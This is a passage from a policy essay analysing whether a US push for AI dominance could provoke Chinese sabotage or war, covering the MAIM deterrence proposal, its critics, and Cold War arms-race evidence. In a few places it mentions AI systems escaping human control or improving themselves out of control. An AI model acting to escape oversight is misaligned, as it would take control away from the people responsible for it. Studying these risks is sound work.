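The case treats China as a single rational actor with only one decision to make, and it leaves out the option of racing harder. Its most important simplification is assuming that war settles the matter for good. A strike on an AI project might only delay it, because the engineers would keep their knowledge and copies of the model could survive elsewhere.

An operation short of war that stops the project with probability *q* and otherwise changes nothing improves China's prospects by 5*pq*, so it is worthwhile if 5*pq* is greater than the loss China takes by carrying it out. A bombing raid with a loss of 3 and an even chance of success is never worthwhile, because *p*, a probability, would have to exceed 1.2. A covert operation with a loss of 0.5 and a one-in-five chance of success is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 0.5.

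So a government that would never consider bombing a data centre may still find a cheap, unreliable and deniable method attractive. This assumes that the victim would not start a war over a failed operation, and that a stopped project never restarts. If the project restarts after a year, the delay helps the saboteur only if it uses the time to catch up or negotiate.

### When the rival cannot see the project

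In practice, Beijing would have to estimate *p*, which we have so far treated as known, from satellite pictures, stolen documents and speeches. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that this kind of uncertainty can lead to war. In their model, a rising state decides whether to build up its power. If its rival can see the build-up, the threat of preventive war is usually enough to deter it, because few governments will start something that gets them attacked. War becomes likely when the rival cannot see well and has to guess. It may then attack a programme that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

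In the worked case, Beijing cannot tell whether America is running a crash programme, for which *p* would be 0.9, or ordinary commercial development, for which it would be 0.3. War would mean a loss of 3. If Beijing thinks the two are equally likely, it estimates *p* at 0.6 and waits. If a belligerent White House announcement then leads Beijing to put the chance of a crash programme at 70 per cent, its estimate of *p* rises to 0.72 and it attacks. There is a 30 per cent chance that the target is a commercial project that was much less of a threat.

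An open US push can therefore have opposite effects, depending on what the US discloses. If it opened its sites and budgets, Beijing could see what it was dealing with, and both sides could bargain before the project got far. But declaring the ambition without giving access to the facts gives Beijing a reason to assume the worst.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes a disagreement about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps considers the long, uncertain period before AGI the most dangerous, because governments would be guessing about each other throughout. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would give them a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that a fast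 race makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency at least as much as on speed, and competitors have strong reasons to hide their progress. A fast, secretive race would leave governments guessing about each other while companies and countries cut corners.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 three Americans published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper proposing a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this is meant to deter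 every state from trying.

The paper describes a ladder of escalation. A worried state begins by spying on what its rival is building. It can then move to covert sabotage, to cyberattacks that it makes little effort to hide, and to missile or bomb strikes on data centres. At the top rung, it threatens targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think strikes will probably be unnecessary, because the lower rungs should be enough.

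"Superintelligence Strategy" presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) more as a description of the current situation than as a plan. It argues that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and that a nuclear power that feared for its survival would be unlikely to hold back just because no treaty told it to interfere. It therefore also opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which would work only if China accepted permanent inferiority, when China would be more likely to act against it. MAIM in effect turns the claim that a push for dominance backfires into a policy. The paper does not oppose all competition. It recommends that America use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and that it keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

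RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more pessimistic result than MAIM, under which the threat of sabotage is supposed to make actual sabotage unnecessary. In the paper's simplest game, a prisoner's dilemma played once, the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but instead they constantly sabotage each other. Later versions have the two sides play repeatedly, and add "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes.

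For the threat to deter, a rival must be able to see what the other side is doing, and both must know which step will bring an attack. The sabotage has to work, and the saboteur must be willing to accept the consequences. A state that stops short of that step must also be able to trust that nobody will sabotage it anyway, or it has no reason to hold back.

### Where the critics think it breaks

Three replies appeared within weeks or months of the proposal. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to frontier AI, looked for changes that would let the proposal meet the conditions for deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI Advantage*. Their doubts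 are mainly about visibility, red lines and whether sabotage would succeed.

Rivals can probably see each other's AI projects well enough at the moment. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects easier to see and to disrupt. But they think a sabotage regime stays stable only while both remain true, and neither is certain to last. The most important advances may not be visible from outside. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show that a new training method has just doubled what the machines inside can do. MAIM's answer is espionage, the bottom rung of its escalation ladder.

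Barnett and Scher point out that, under that answer, AI companies would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for a rival state to watch the project and sabotage it. That balance would be hard to strike. It also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's condition for a successful push, which is that American laboratories keep Chinese intelligence out. If the United States met that condition, MAIM would no longer restrain it, so China would have a reason to act before the stronger security was in place.

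Red lines are harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons, because no event as obvious as a nuclear attack separates a very good coding assistant from a system that can do AI research by itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry above all about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI with little human involvement and progress accelerates out of control. That fear is sensible, but a red line based on it would be hard to enforce because companies hand over their research to AI one task at a time. If Beijing draws the line at AI doing half the work and Washington at all of it, America could cross the Chinese line without noticing. A rival that waits for certainty may be too late, but if it acts early it will be sabotaging a business.

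A defender of MAIM can fairly say that deterrence has never needed perfect clarity. Nobody knows exactly what would bring the United States into a war over Taiwan, and that uncertainty may make China careful. But the two countries have had decades of crises in which to learn each other's limits over Taiwan, and they have had no such practice with AI.

The last doubt is whether the sabotage would work. Nuclear deterrence works because enough weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker in return. MAIM has no such second strike and depends instead on sabotage succeeding, possibly repeatedly, against a project that may keep copies of its work in several places. The experts whom Rendall and colleagues cite disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough. A threat that might fail can still deter a government with little to gain, but it is less likely to stop the kind MAIM was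 designed for, one that believes it could gain control of the world.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that a flawed deterrent may still be better than an unrestrained race. Barnett and Scher's own ratings give this some support. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as high if the US government races to build it, but middling under the threat of sabotage, because development would go more slowly. However, they rate the danger of war as high in both cases, compared with middling in today's company-led world and low under the coordinated halt they favour. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers with a declared preference, and nobody has data to check them against.

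If the critics are right, China may still try to sabotage an American project, even if it doubts that it will succeed. But fear of sabotage could not be relied on to keep both countries from starting such projects. The result would resemble RAND's game more than the nuclear standoff, with frequent interference and an unknown risk that one operation goes too far.

### Making the project harder to hurt

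RAND researchers have since proposed an alternative that is almost the opposite. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. They want to deter attacks and keep American progress going by making the country's AI ecosystem more resilient. Karl Mueller had criticised MAIM the year before.

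In the worked case, resilience lowers *q*, the chance that an operation succeeds. If a covert operation with a cost of 0.5 would work only one time in 20 instead of one in five, it would no longer be worthwhile at any value of *p*. But resilience does not lower *p*. If Beijing could no longer sabotage the project and was convinced that America was about to gain a decisive advantage, it would have to choose between submission and something much worse. Katzke and Futerman raised a similar objection to better security against theft.

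MAIM deters states from starting a project by leaving each side's project vulnerable. Rideout instead protects the project so that rivals see little point in attacking it. Rideout is better if AI will spread and its advantages will be temporary, because a rival can then safely wait. But if the first state to build AGI could dominate the rest, Rideout would protect what the others feared. Frelinger and Mueller therefore treat the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as part of what makes an all-out race dangerous.

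Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues adds that a government can also avert attacks by threatening to punish them or by making peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology. The threat of punishment suits missile strikes, whose origin is obvious, but works poorly against secret sabotage. A government can hardly retaliate before it knows whom to blame, and a failed training run may not be sabotage, since runs also fail for ordinary reasons.

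### How likely is an outright attack?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash judged preventive attack unlikely but possible in their RAND working paper, *The risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced artificial intelligence* (2025). The worked case shows why both parts of that judgement are reasonable. An attacker needs to believe that its rival will soon be dominant, that a strike will stop it, and that the consequences are bearable. It will rarely believe all three when the rival is a nuclear power. Beijing will have more doubt that the American project matters while it is early enough to stop, and by the time Beijing is sure that the project is about to succeed, it will probably be hard to stop.

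The first belief would be much easier to hold if an AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, which is the exception Rendall and colleagues allow, or if the United States had a string of successes that Chinese officials had thought impossible. The risk of attack could stay very low for years and then rise within months, so a long quiet period would be weak evidence that the risk will stay low.

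An AI race could also lead to war less directly, through Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that the race would add to the existing tension and make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. It would be enough for both sides to care more about the island than they used to and have less time to back down, even if no Chinese leader chose to attack a US data center over what AI might do in the future.

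### Would AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Most of the argument so far depends on whether a state can gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made this point on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Even a state with far better AI will find it hard to impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival if nuclear deterrence survives, but without deterrence it might be able to dominate everyone.

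Fearon, whose 1995 paper explained why states fight over shifts in power, doubts that this shift is coming. In his chapter in the 2025 collection, he argues that to cause it, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success. Meanwhile, the other side would be adding decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Andrew Lim suggested to Fearon that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the nuclear powers could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and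 Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

A perfect defence looks even harder. Attackers can build missiles that change course unpredictably and send decoys along with them, and they can also deliver a bomb without using a missile.

Fearon uses North Korea to show what a modest arsenal can do. It has 7 per cent of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the side that cares more may bid higher by running a greater risk. An AI-powered economy would make America stronger in a conventional war, but it would not necessarily make America willing to run greater risks in a nuclear crisis.

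He is also impatient with arguments that assume AGI could do anything physics permits. If it could, he writes, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, at once. Racing would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. This is a problem for people who want America to race because they think superintelligence would be all-powerful.

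Others are less sure. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent systems could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, thinks he could be right, but also that arsenals might prove quite resistant. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command systems. Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can define it, and they repeat a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

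Fearon's argument is strongest on how confident an attacker must be. A first strike on a nuclear power is worth trying only if it is almost certain to work, and no planner, however clever, can be that sure of an untested plan. He is less persuasive about inventions that neither side foresees, and he concedes that highly effective mind control would change everything. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that escape human control, which is what many opponents of racing fear most.

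If he is right, China's *p* should be low and a preventive attack would be a blunder. His reasoning also weakens the case for the push, because America would be running large risks for an advantage that would not be decisive. The United States could still gain much wealth and better conventional forces, perhaps enough to matter in a fight over marginal territory, but this is less than Aschenbrenner describes.

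Even if deterrence survives, it can become more dangerous. A state that fears for its arsenal will build more weapons and keep them readier to fire. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker nuclear power losing ground might even hand launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system for automating a launch is a partial precedent. The US push would then have provoked a dangerous response even though nobody had attacked American data centres.

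Beijing also has to share Fearon's view. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. Brundage warns of an "imperative to strike first" if a state concludes that its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Americans who argue for racing give Beijing reason to think this is possible, because their essays promising a decisive advantage are also available in China.

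### The same logic with America behind

In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what the United States should do if China were about to win the race to AGI. He assumes, without predicting it, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what would follow, including for a state that lacks AGI while its rival has it.

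The options Stokes discusses resemble MAIM's ladder. According to extracts in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the state that is behind could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and he calls attacks with missiles and bombs the final option and "the most dangerous". Quoted in Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, he explains that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as conduct short of war, whereas bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

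One of the nine recommendations in Stokes's CNAS report is an exercise to work out when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. At an online event reported in Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine such scenarios. The report does not recommend bombing China, though the headlines made it sound as if it did. TechRadar phrased the idea as an instruction, and Dir.bg's headline had Stokes saying that America should bomb the data centres if it lost the race. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, was closer to the recommendation, since such an exercise would have to consider strikes, but "it's time" suggests an urgency that the recommendation lacks.

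Stokes openly recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The headlines did not mention this, though it is much more likely than an air raid. He also wants diplomatic channels on AI with both China and allies, and better ways to track how close anyone is to AGI. He shares some of Fearon's scepticism. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail.

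The CNAS report is useful evidence of how strategists think, although a think tank's report is not government policy. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, stressed how close CNAS is to official Washington. An American who doubts that AGI guarantees dominance, and who knows how dangerous strikes would be, still wants his government to study when it should intervene. It would be strange if nobody in Beijing had thought the same way about an American lead. If Chinese planners share his view that cyberattacks might not bring serious retaliation, they will see sabotage of American laboratories as low-risk, and in the worked case low-risk sabotage is worth attempting even when it seldom succeeds.

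Dir.bg pointed out that the report does not consider how China would probably respond to the bombing of its data centres. The exercise Stokes recommends would at least require someone to play the Chinese side.

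## What earlier arms races show

No country has yet gone to war over superintelligence, so the evidence on how rivals react to a push for dominance has to come from races over older weapons. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist, was the first to describe such reactions with equations. He wanted to understand why countries that said they wanted peace kept arming against each other.

### Richardson's equations

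Call the arms spending of two countries *x* and *y*. In Richardson's model it changes over time like this:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how much the expense of its own arms holds it back. The grievances, *g* and *h*, stand for whatever would make a country arm even if the other had no weapons. If *ab* exceeds *kl*, the expense eventually outweighs the fear and spending levels off. If *kl* is larger, each increase brings a bigger one in reply, and the equations set no limit on spending.

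If *a* = *b* = 1, *k* = *l* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 1, spending stops changing when *x* = 0.5*y* + 1 and *y* = 0.5*x* + 1, so both countries settle at 2. If the first country then becomes more ambitious and its *g* rises to 2, it settles at 3.33 and its rival at 2.67. The rival's own grievance has not changed, so its extra 0.67 is purely a response to the first country's spending. The first country spends 1.33 more than before to gain a lead of 0.67.

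That is a small lead for such an increase, and the trade-off gets worse if the two countries fear each other more. With *k* and *l* at 0.9, both start at 10, and the same rise in *g* takes them to 15.3 and 14.7. The first country has then added 5.3 to gain a lead of about 0.5. A push can also give the rival a new grievance. If that raises *h* to 2 as well in the original example, both countries settle at 4 and neither has a lead.

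Economists have tried for decades to fit Richardson's equations to real military budgets. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) describes these attempts as generally unsuccessful. Greece and Turkey ought to be a good test, since they are neighbours with a long history of hostility. Their budgets were linked over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's model requires.

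The model's assumptions are part of the problem. Sheikh and Aslam point out in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* that it treats each country as a single actor and all weapons as one kind. It also assumes that the strength of the reaction is fixed. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, consider this unlikely in theory and find that the data mostly support their view. Looking at only two countries is also not enough, because India, for example, arms against China as well as Pakistan. Spending may depend on the whole relationship between two hostile states and on events around them, as Dunne has also suggested.

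So nobody should expect to predict Chinese spending on AI by plugging American spending into a formula. Countries may still react to each other, but by different amounts at different times. Dunne and Smith think average estimates are still useful for working out what one country's build-up costs another. They also warn that researchers have concentrated on rivals who accumulate similar weapons, because those races are the easiest to measure. Unequal contests over quality, they say, may matter more.

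The countries in Richardson's model also don't choose how much to arm. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, built a model in which two states decide in each period whether to add a unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. Two similar states that value conquest and care enough about the future build until neither could win by adding one more unit unnoticed. They stop at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(*m* − 1). Each state needs one unit if an attacker must have a three-to-one advantage, and 11 if an advantage of 1.1 to one is enough.

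An arms race can therefore end in a stable peace, as believers in "peace through strength" argue. But in a fuller version of the model, the two sides may fight at the start if building up to the stable level of arms would cost too much. That level is also higher when each side has trouble seeing what the other is building. Both points are discouraging for AI, because outsiders can easily miss a software advance and many people think a small lead could be decisive.

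### Four cases from the Cold War

Military budgets leave out much of what rivals do, such as spying, planning attacks and cheating on treaties. Individual cases are more informative about these actions.

**The atomic bomb.** The United States built the bomb without telling the Soviet Union, its ally against Germany, but Stalin found out. Spies in Britain sent Moscow reports from 1941, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, later passed on details of the plutonium bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, a sign that they might be working on a bomb.

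The Soviet atomic bomb effort stayed small until the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Two weeks later Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The war had ruined the country, and the programme relied heavily on prison labour. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, when the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have tested a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage.

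America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, but it didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin. The United States then developed the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon within a year of the first American test. Stalin would probably have wanted an atomic bomb whatever Washington did, once physicists knew that one was possible. But although he had known about the American project for years, he made the Soviet one urgent only after the American bomb had been shown to work. If Chinese leaders react similarly, a striking demonstration of what AI can do might provoke them far more than speeches or spending plans. Supporters of a push can reply that an American monopoly was much better than a Soviet one would have been for those four years.

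**China's nuclear sites.** According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force in the early 1960s to stop China from getting the bomb. His officials looked at sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and even using tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised the idea of joint action with Nikita Khrushchev, without success. Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

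The expected military burden was part of the reason, as Fuhrmann notes. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), which reconstructs the episode from declassified papers, also describes State Department analysis predicting that a small Chinese arsenal would have a fairly small effect. China's leaders knew they were vulnerable. American nuclear threats in the 1950s had helped persuade them to seek a bomb, and from 1964 they moved much of their heavy industry into the mountainous interior, at enormous expense, partly to protect it from attack.

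This is the closest of the four cases to a Chinese strike on American AI, with the roles reversed. The American government even asked its main enemy for help against China, which did not yet have a warhead. It then decided that it could tolerate a nuclear-armed China, because the United States would remain far stronger for decades. A government that expected to remain permanently weaker than its rival might be less patient.

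In March 1983 Ronald Reagan publicly announced research into a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", is a good parallel to an open bid for decisive advantage, because a working shield would have neutralized the Soviet nuclear deterrent.

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, traced the Soviet Union's reaction to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) through Soviet documents. The defence industry used SDI to win approval for large packages of work on missile defence and space weapons. Many of the projects were old, and most made little progress, though a mock-up of an orbiting laser station was launched in May 1987 and fell into the Pacific. Soviet scientists advised that decoys and other countermeasures would defeat a shield for much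 less than it would cost to build one, and the leadership eventually agreed.

The United States spent roughly $30 billion over a decade on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile shield, and never deployed it. SDI also hindered disarmament. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to enormous cuts in their nuclear forces, but Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

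Of the four cases, SDI is the best evidence that a push for dominance does not always set off a matching race. The Soviet response was limited because Soviet experts concluded that the shield would not work and so did not need to be matched. A Chinese government that doubted the promises made for superintelligence might react just as mildly, but one that believed them would have no cheap countermeasure, except perhaps sabotage.

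**Biological weapons.** One country's restraint can also fail to stop a rival from arming. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stocks destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme. Soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories, and greatly expanded its own programme.

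Disbelief was part of the explanation, but *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, also describes how leading Soviet biologists used the military promise of genetic engineering to win support for their neglected field. The Americans may have added to the disbelief, because the FBI had been using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports about secret weapons research, chiefly on nerve gas. The Soviet programme harmed the country's own citizens first, when an anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

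This case is a better argument for inspections than for a race, because neither Moscow nor Washington could check on the other. An advocate of racing could still plausibly use it to argue that if the United States paused AI development alone, Beijing might conclude that the American work had continued in secret and carry on with its own. The case also shows how hard it is to tell a trust dilemma from deadlock. Even an observer who knew everything about the Soviet laboratories would have had to guess whether the Soviets would have stopped if they had believed Nixon.

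### Do arms races lead to war?

Four famous cases are not a representative sample of arms races. Since the 1970s political scientists have tried to get better evidence by counting "militarised disputes", in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and comparing those that followed an arms race with those that did not.

Michael Wallace started the debate with a very strong result in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). Paul Diehl could not reproduce it and published a much weaker one in 1983. Susan Sample reran the tests in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), using several measures of an arms race and several lists of disputes. The last row shows one of her comparisons, which uses Diehl's measure and a larger set of disputes involving major powers.

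| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace's figures depend heavily on the two world wars, because he split each war into many pairs of countries and counted every pair. His measure probably also picked up one-sided build-ups. Diehl's gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. If arms races made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the larger comparison would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Sample found a positive link with every measure and every list she tried, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars changed her results little.

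So disputes after an arms race became wars about three times as often. Nearly three quarters of them still ended without one.

A correlation like this can arise even if arms races do not cause war, because rivals that expect a war also arm for it. Suppose there are 100 pairs of countries. Twenty are bitter enemies with a 30 per cent chance of war, and the other 80 are wary of each other, with a 5 per cent chance. Fifteen of the bitter pairs and eight of the wary ones have an arms race, but the weapons do not change the chance of war. On average, war would then follow in 21 per cent of the pairs that armed and 7 per cent of those that did not. Differences in hostility alone would therefore produce a gap nearly as large as the one in the table.

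Another weakness of a list of disputes is that it leaves out every arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding a confrontation. If weapons keep the peace in this way, a study that covers only disputes won't show the effect.

*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) dealt with both problems. It identified arms races between countries that were strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, without regard to whether a dispute followed. Arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. The researchers also used a statistical model that separates the process leading to a dispute from the one leading to war, to allow for hostility that might cause both arming and war, and still found no sign of deterrence.

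This is the best evidence that arms races make matters worse, although no statistical model can fully capture what a government expects its enemy to do. Nearly all the wars between great powers in the past two centuries happened before both sides had nuclear weapons, so a rate from that era may not apply to the United States and China. The finding also concerns only races, in which both sides arm. A country whose rival is already arming has to choose between racing and falling behind, and falling behind may also be dangerous.

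### When states attack a rival's programme

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars already under way. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Israel launched surprise raids on a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, when it was not fighting either country. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

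*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines every occasion up to 2000 on which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. It found that this was more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the country with the programme had a highly autocratic government, and when their foreign policies diverged. The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006), and other researchers got the same figures when they reran the analysis in 2020. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not a probability of attack.

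More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. This seems to conflict with the decisions not to bomb China in 1964 or North Korea in 1994, which Fuhrmann himself attributes partly to the expected military consequences. The discrepancy may arise because the study groups attacks that governments only considered with attacks they carried out. Fear of retaliation may strongly deter governments from carrying out an attack but do little to deter them from planning one.

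All the targets in the statistical study were countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States has thousands. Fuhrmann lists a few occasions when governments considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a state that already had the bomb. Some influential Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow seriously considered attacking Chinese facilities during the 1969 border crisis. The only case on his list that led to an attack was in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the Gulf War and missed. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a preventive attack over AI is unlikely but possible.

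American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea, so the two countries have the violent history that Fuhrmann and Kreps found important. But the United States is a democracy, and none of the countries without nuclear weapons whose nuclear programmes were attacked was one. Fuhrmann puts this down to the legislatures and courts that restrain democratic leaders. Chinese planners would probably be less confident that Congress would restrain a US president.

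The odds of success also matter. Iraq and Syria each had one critical site when Israel struck, whereas an attacker would have had to destroy many sites to stop Iran. American AI development is spread over many companies and data centres, which makes it more like Iran's programme. Even a successful raid can backfire. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Israel's destruction of the Iraqi reactor pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much more determined effort to build a bomb.

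### How far the comparison with AI holds

Missiles have little use except to threaten or destroy, so a country that builds many is probably reacting to an enemy. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so China would want data centres for its factories and hospitals even if America had none. In Richardson's terms, *g* and *h* are both large, so rapid growth in both countries is poor evidence that either is reacting to the other. Katzke and Futerman defend the comparison with weapons only for superintelligence that arrives as a sudden leap, as the atomic bomb did.

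Private companies also lead AI development, and they benefit when politicians believe in a national race. Rendall and colleagues think this resembles earlier episodes in which groups that had inside knowledge and stood to gain from a tougher policy exaggerated a foreign threat.

AI models are also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Soviet spies had the essentials of the plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years and an entire new industry to make one. Someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. American leads in AI may therefore be shorter than the nuclear monopoly was, which would make a push for dominance less rewarding. Shorter leads might also make a push less frightening, because a rival that expects to catch up soon has less reason to attack.

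Nuclear rivals could also track each other's progress. American aircraft detected the fallout from the Soviet test of 1949 within days, and satellites later let each side count the other's missile silos. Nothing in AI is as easy to count, so governments would find it harder to recognise the point in Fearon's model where both sides can safely stop.

### Is it an arms race at all?

Some scholars think the term "arms race" is a mistake. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou explain that a mutual military build-up is an arms race only if each side is arming because of the other. They also note that these motives are hard to measure, even for Greece and Turkey after decades of research.

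Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not meet the usual academic definition of an arms race, which requires rivals to increase their military spending or forces unusually fast in response to each other. Military AI took up a small part of defence budgets. Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous, chiefly because people who believe they are in an arms race may rush unsafe systems into service. Spending on AI has grown enormously since he wrote, but most of the increase is commercial, so his objection to the word "arms" is still reasonable.

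In a related argument, Rendall and colleagues question whether the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. The two countries have not surrounded AI with the secrecy and controls that they gave to nuclear weapons, and Washington has at times loosened its export controls on powerful chips, which would be odd during a race. China, at least in public, does not talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But public behaviour is limited evidence of what a state is doing. The Soviet Union was a founding supporter of the ban on biological weapons, yet it secretly ran a large programme to develop them.

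Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, raised a different objection in *AI is not an arms race* (2023). In a classic arms race, one side can at least hope to win, but if the race is to build an AI that nobody can control, the AI may win instead of either side.

"Arms race" is a poor description of two economies buying chips mainly to make money. The term would fit better if either government decided that AI was about to give the other a decisive advantage. Calling the competition an arms race could also help start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel it has to once the idea of a race takes hold.

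## What China did after American moves

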